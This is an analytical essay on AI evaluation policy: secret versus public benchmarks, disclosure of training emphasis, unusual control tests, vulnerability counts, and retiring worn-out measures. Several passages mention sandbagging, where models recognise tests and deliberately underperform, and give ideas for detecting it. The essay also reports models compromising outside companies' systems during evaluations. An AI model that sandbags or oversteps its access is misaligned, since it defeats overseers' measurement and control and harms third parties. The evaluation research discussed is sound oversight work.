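A developer can aim at four public tests as easily as at one. The usual remedy is to keep the tests private, and Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, give a mathematical argument for doing so. Their model has an evaluator and a developer, and makes these assumptions:

- There is a finite set of tasks, each with a weight for how much it matters to society.
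- The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't.
- The evaluator wants a high weighted average over all the tasks, including those it has never heard of.
- The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then picks the model with the highest expected score.

In this model, no test items leak and every gain on a tested task is real, but a developer that knows the tasks has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's list is incomplete, no fixed, published selection from it can guarantee the best AI model for society, because an untested task could always matter a great deal and need a different AI model. A published test can still work well in some cases. In a deep world, where one ability governs everything, training on the tested tasks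 would improve the others too.

Their remedy is for the evaluator to keep its list secret and draw a task from it at random. The developer then does best by training for every task it thinks might come up. Suppose the evaluator has cyber tasks on websites and office networks, but none on industrial equipment. If it publishes the list, the developer can ignore industrial equipment. If the list is secret and the developer thinks such tasks may be on it, the developer has reason to train for them too.

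How well this works depends on what the developer believes:

loss to society ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. D measures, from 0 to 1, how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from society's weights. The loss cannot exceed B, so the guarantee adds nothing once D reaches a quarter.

A score from one random task is also very noisy. Using k tasks divides the variance by roughly k, but each round then reveals more about the test. If the developer's beliefs match society's weights at the start, the limit on the loss after repeated rounds is

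4 × B × (tasks seen ÷ (tasks seen + all tasks))

With 400 tasks and ten revealed per round, the fraction in brackets is 20% after ten rounds. After 14 rounds it exceeds 25%, and the guarantee no longer holds. Truong and colleagues therefore want the evaluator to keep looking for gaps in its test, for example through incident reports and audits, and to shift the test towards those gaps so that what the developer has learned goes out of date. If each correction replaces a tenth of the test's mix, the fraction levels off at 20%.

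Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation with 400 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and eight underlying skills, of which the evaluator knew four. The loss from leakage kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but rose and then fell with them. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the test, which they note is how many benchmarks work by default. Even then, the loss averaged only a few hundredths per round, on a scale where average scores ran from about 0.25 to 0.55.

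A risk watcher differs from the evaluator in the model because nobody wants developers to broaden an AI's skill at making pathogens. But a developer who can't predict the test still has less reason to specialise in it, so the score remains a fairer sample of skills outside the test. The model also assumes that developers want high scores, whereas a developer facing a tripwire may want a low one. Keeping the test secret should help there too, since a developer who can't predict the test can't remove only the dangerous knowledge it covers.

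Keeping the tests secret doesn't change what developers emphasise in training, because a developer with paying customers for code will train on code whatever the tests contain. It doesn't stop sandbagging either, since a model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test.

### What secrecy costs

Making a test private can also make it more misleading. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 13 benchmarks, and compared each benchmark score with how well the models met users' needs. Making every benchmark private narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks but widened it on three.

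One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning. Its private version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the simulated developers had trained more heavily. Scores rose, but the models were no more useful to the people who needed them. Dave and colleagues built such differences between versions into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common they are. But a watcher who replaces a public test with a private one should check that both reward the same skills.

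Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. On OpenAI's replacement for the test, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Scores on the new test have room to rise, but nobody can place a 39% on the old trend line. Running several older models on both tests partly links the two sets of scores. Epoch AI also has a method for putting many benchmarks on one scale, which it describes as an early attempt.

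The 5.5% figure became uncertain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed it to 11.5% after launch, then said it was looking into changing it back because the higher figure came from a reasoning level OpenAI doesn't sell. Astra's odds of success are 11 times GPT-5.6 Sol's using 5.5%, but only five times using 11.5%. If the test were public, outsiders could rerun it and settle the matter.

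Whoever runs a private test can also influence what its results appear to show. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that they can decide which abilities to include and when to retire unfavourable items. A reasonable compromise is for an independent body to hold the tasks, let a second body inspect them, and publish them after retiring them. This requires a steady supply of new tasks, which is hard to maintain. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, an academic evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

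### Asking developers what they trained on

The most direct way to learn about training emphasis is to ask developers. A useful disclosure would give the share of training compute that went to code, cyber, biology and other domains, and how those shares had changed since the last model. In the earlier invented example, a jump in cyber normally raised the estimated chance of danger in biology to 50%, but only to 24% if developers were training heavily on code. With an honest disclosure, the watcher could tell which figure is closer.

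Developers publish little of this now. OpenAI's announcement mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but gives no amounts. Dave and colleagues treat developers' real allocation of effort as unobservable. They list forced disclosure among the policies their simulation could test, but they haven't tested it. They expect developers to be tempted to window-dress.

Developers could easily report misleading figures because the categories are vague. For example, a developer could count thousands of security repairs as ordinary coding. It would be better to ask them how many training tasks reward a model for crashing, breaking into or taking control of software. Developers could object that these figures reveal their plans to competitors. They could give the figures to a government tester in confidence, but other watchers would then have to trust the tester.

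Disclosure creates its own Goodhart problem. If watchers worry less about biology when a developer discloses heavy cyber training, a developer that wants to avoid new biology safeguards has an incentive to overstate that training. Watchers should therefore check the disclosure against other evidence, such as whether the model's gains are concentrated in cyber.

### An unusual test as a control

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suggested finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and seeing whether scores on it rise with general capability. He wanted to tell the deep and contingent explanations apart, but such a test could also serve as a control for a watch. If scores on the cyber and unusual tests jump together, general capability has probably risen, and other domains need checking soon. Training emphasis is the more likely cause if only cyber scores jump.

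One difficulty is that outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Burnham also suspected that tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention. A watcher who picks a test because the best models do badly on it starts with an ability that has lagged behind, and may underestimate how connected abilities are. It is better to choose the test before seeing any scores.

Epoch AI has since built a test of this kind, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026). It has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the single best move in each. Epoch AI keeps the game secret and withholds the prompt, example positions and transcripts. Its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at the puzzles, although developers seem unlikely to have post-trained them on this game.

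That is modest evidence that abilities carry over. The puzzles resemble chess puzzles, so practice at other board games might explain some of the gain. The test is also short, so if two models score around 50%, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, though comparing them puzzle by puzzle would narrow that margin.

Unusual tests can also stop being useful quickly. Another of Epoch AI's tests has models play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game, repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence that they did. By October, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score in over half its attempts. According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (Ou and Yen, 2026), it had found one overpowered card, which Epoch AI now bans. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken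 one good trick for a broad advance.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions, are harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard software, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a large increase.

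Astra's score on one control, ARC-AGI-3, jumped, but TNW reports that it scored 61 on the other, Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have gained a general ability that the index misses. But ARC-AGI-3 is a famous test with public practice games, and developers have good reason to aim for a score they can advertise. A watcher should therefore use more than one control and keep them secret, preferably choosing tests too dull to advertise.

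An unusual test can also help detect sandbagging. A board game doesn't look dangerous, so a model that sandbags on tasks that do has no obvious reason to play badly. If scores on such tests rise while biology scores stay flat, the watcher has a reason to run the matched-task comparison.

### Counting events

A watcher can also count things that happen outside tests, such as serious software vulnerabilities in cyber. Epoch AI's count for 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux, was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above in May. A later count by Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, which was roughly five times the highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

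Training on a benchmark can't produce a flaw in real software, so test targeting barely affects these vulnerability counts. The counts would also include flaws found by a model that holds back on tests but works normally for users. Training emphasis remains a problem, because a rise in the counts is still evidence only about cyber capability.

The counts also depend on how hard people search. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and OpenAI launched a similar programme in May. May's count was about 3.6 times the baseline, but a 3.6-fold increase in search effort might explain that even if the models hadn't improved. Nobody has published the total effort, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the rise came from better models.

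Changes in reporting also affect the totals. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* notes that they swelled when Linux began reporting thousands of old bug fixes in 2024. Its monthly figures for all reporting organisations, not just the 21, show 2,926 high and critical vulnerabilities in March 2026 and 2,561 in April, so the jump doesn't line up neatly with the announcement, though Mythos Preview was already finding bugs before then. The total peaked at 8,492 in October and fell to 7,995 in November. The drop could mean that searchers had already found the easier flaws, not that models had stopped improving.

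Events also appear in the data late. Epoch AI dates each vulnerability by its publication, which can be months after its discovery. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* describes Anthropic's policy of giving a software maker 90 days, with an optional 45 more, before publication. A flaw reported on April 7 could therefore stay out of the data until August 20. If a test would reveal an ability in February but the event count reveals it in June, a safeguard that takes six months to build would be ready in December instead of August.

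The events behind vulnerability counts are fairly harmless, since defenders find many of the flaws before attackers can use them. In biology, the event could be an outbreak, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the watch. Near misses are a better choice. In cyber, for example, Anthropic reported that its models had compromised outside companies' systems several times during evaluations, as Epoch AI mentions.

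Goodhart's law applies to events too. Epoch AI normally uses the severity rating that the reporting organisation gives its own flaw. If a high count triggered expensive safeguards, some organisations might rate their flaws as less severe or publish them later.

### Noticing when a measure wears out

All five choices will probably become less reliable over time. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that building a better test each time is necessary but remains "a first-order solution to a second-order problem". The new test faces the same pressures as the old one, so an institution has to notice when a test is becoming less reliable and ask why.

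The management theorist Chris Argyris distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. Applied to benchmarks, single-loop learning means replacing a saturated benchmark with a better one, while double-loop learning means asking why anyone thought the old one was adequate. OpenAI moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro and later had to abandon that too, which looks like a case where a new test wasn't enough.

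Gasser and colleagues list four signs that a benchmark is wearing out: sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the top systems, gains that real-world results don't match, and evidence of contamination. They recommend regular independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless someone revalidates it. They also want a body whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations, and they think no existing AI governance institution can do this yet.

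The Hubble Space Telescope is their example of what happens without such a check. Its mirror passed its tests before launch, but the testing instruments were miscalibrated and nobody made an effective independent cross-check, so the first images were blurred.

The argument for review is persuasive, but the proposal for how to provide it is less so. Shrinking differences between top models may only mean that competitors have caught up. The reviewing body would have its own funders and favourite measures. Sunset clauses are particularly risky for tripwires, because a developer might face no tripwire at all if a test expires before its replacement is ready. It would be safer to treat an expired test as if the model had crossed the threshold, which would also give developers a reason to help replace the test.

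Most of the signs that Gasser and colleagues list concern a single measure, but the link between two domains can break while both tests still work. The prediction that links them therefore needs its own expiry date. Suppose a watcher predicts in January that if cyber task length doubles, virology scores will rise ten points within six months. In July, someone who didn't design the watch checks the prediction. If cyber task length doubled but virology scores stayed flat, and the same thing happens again by the following January, the watcher should test biology directly instead of treating cyber as a sign of danger there.
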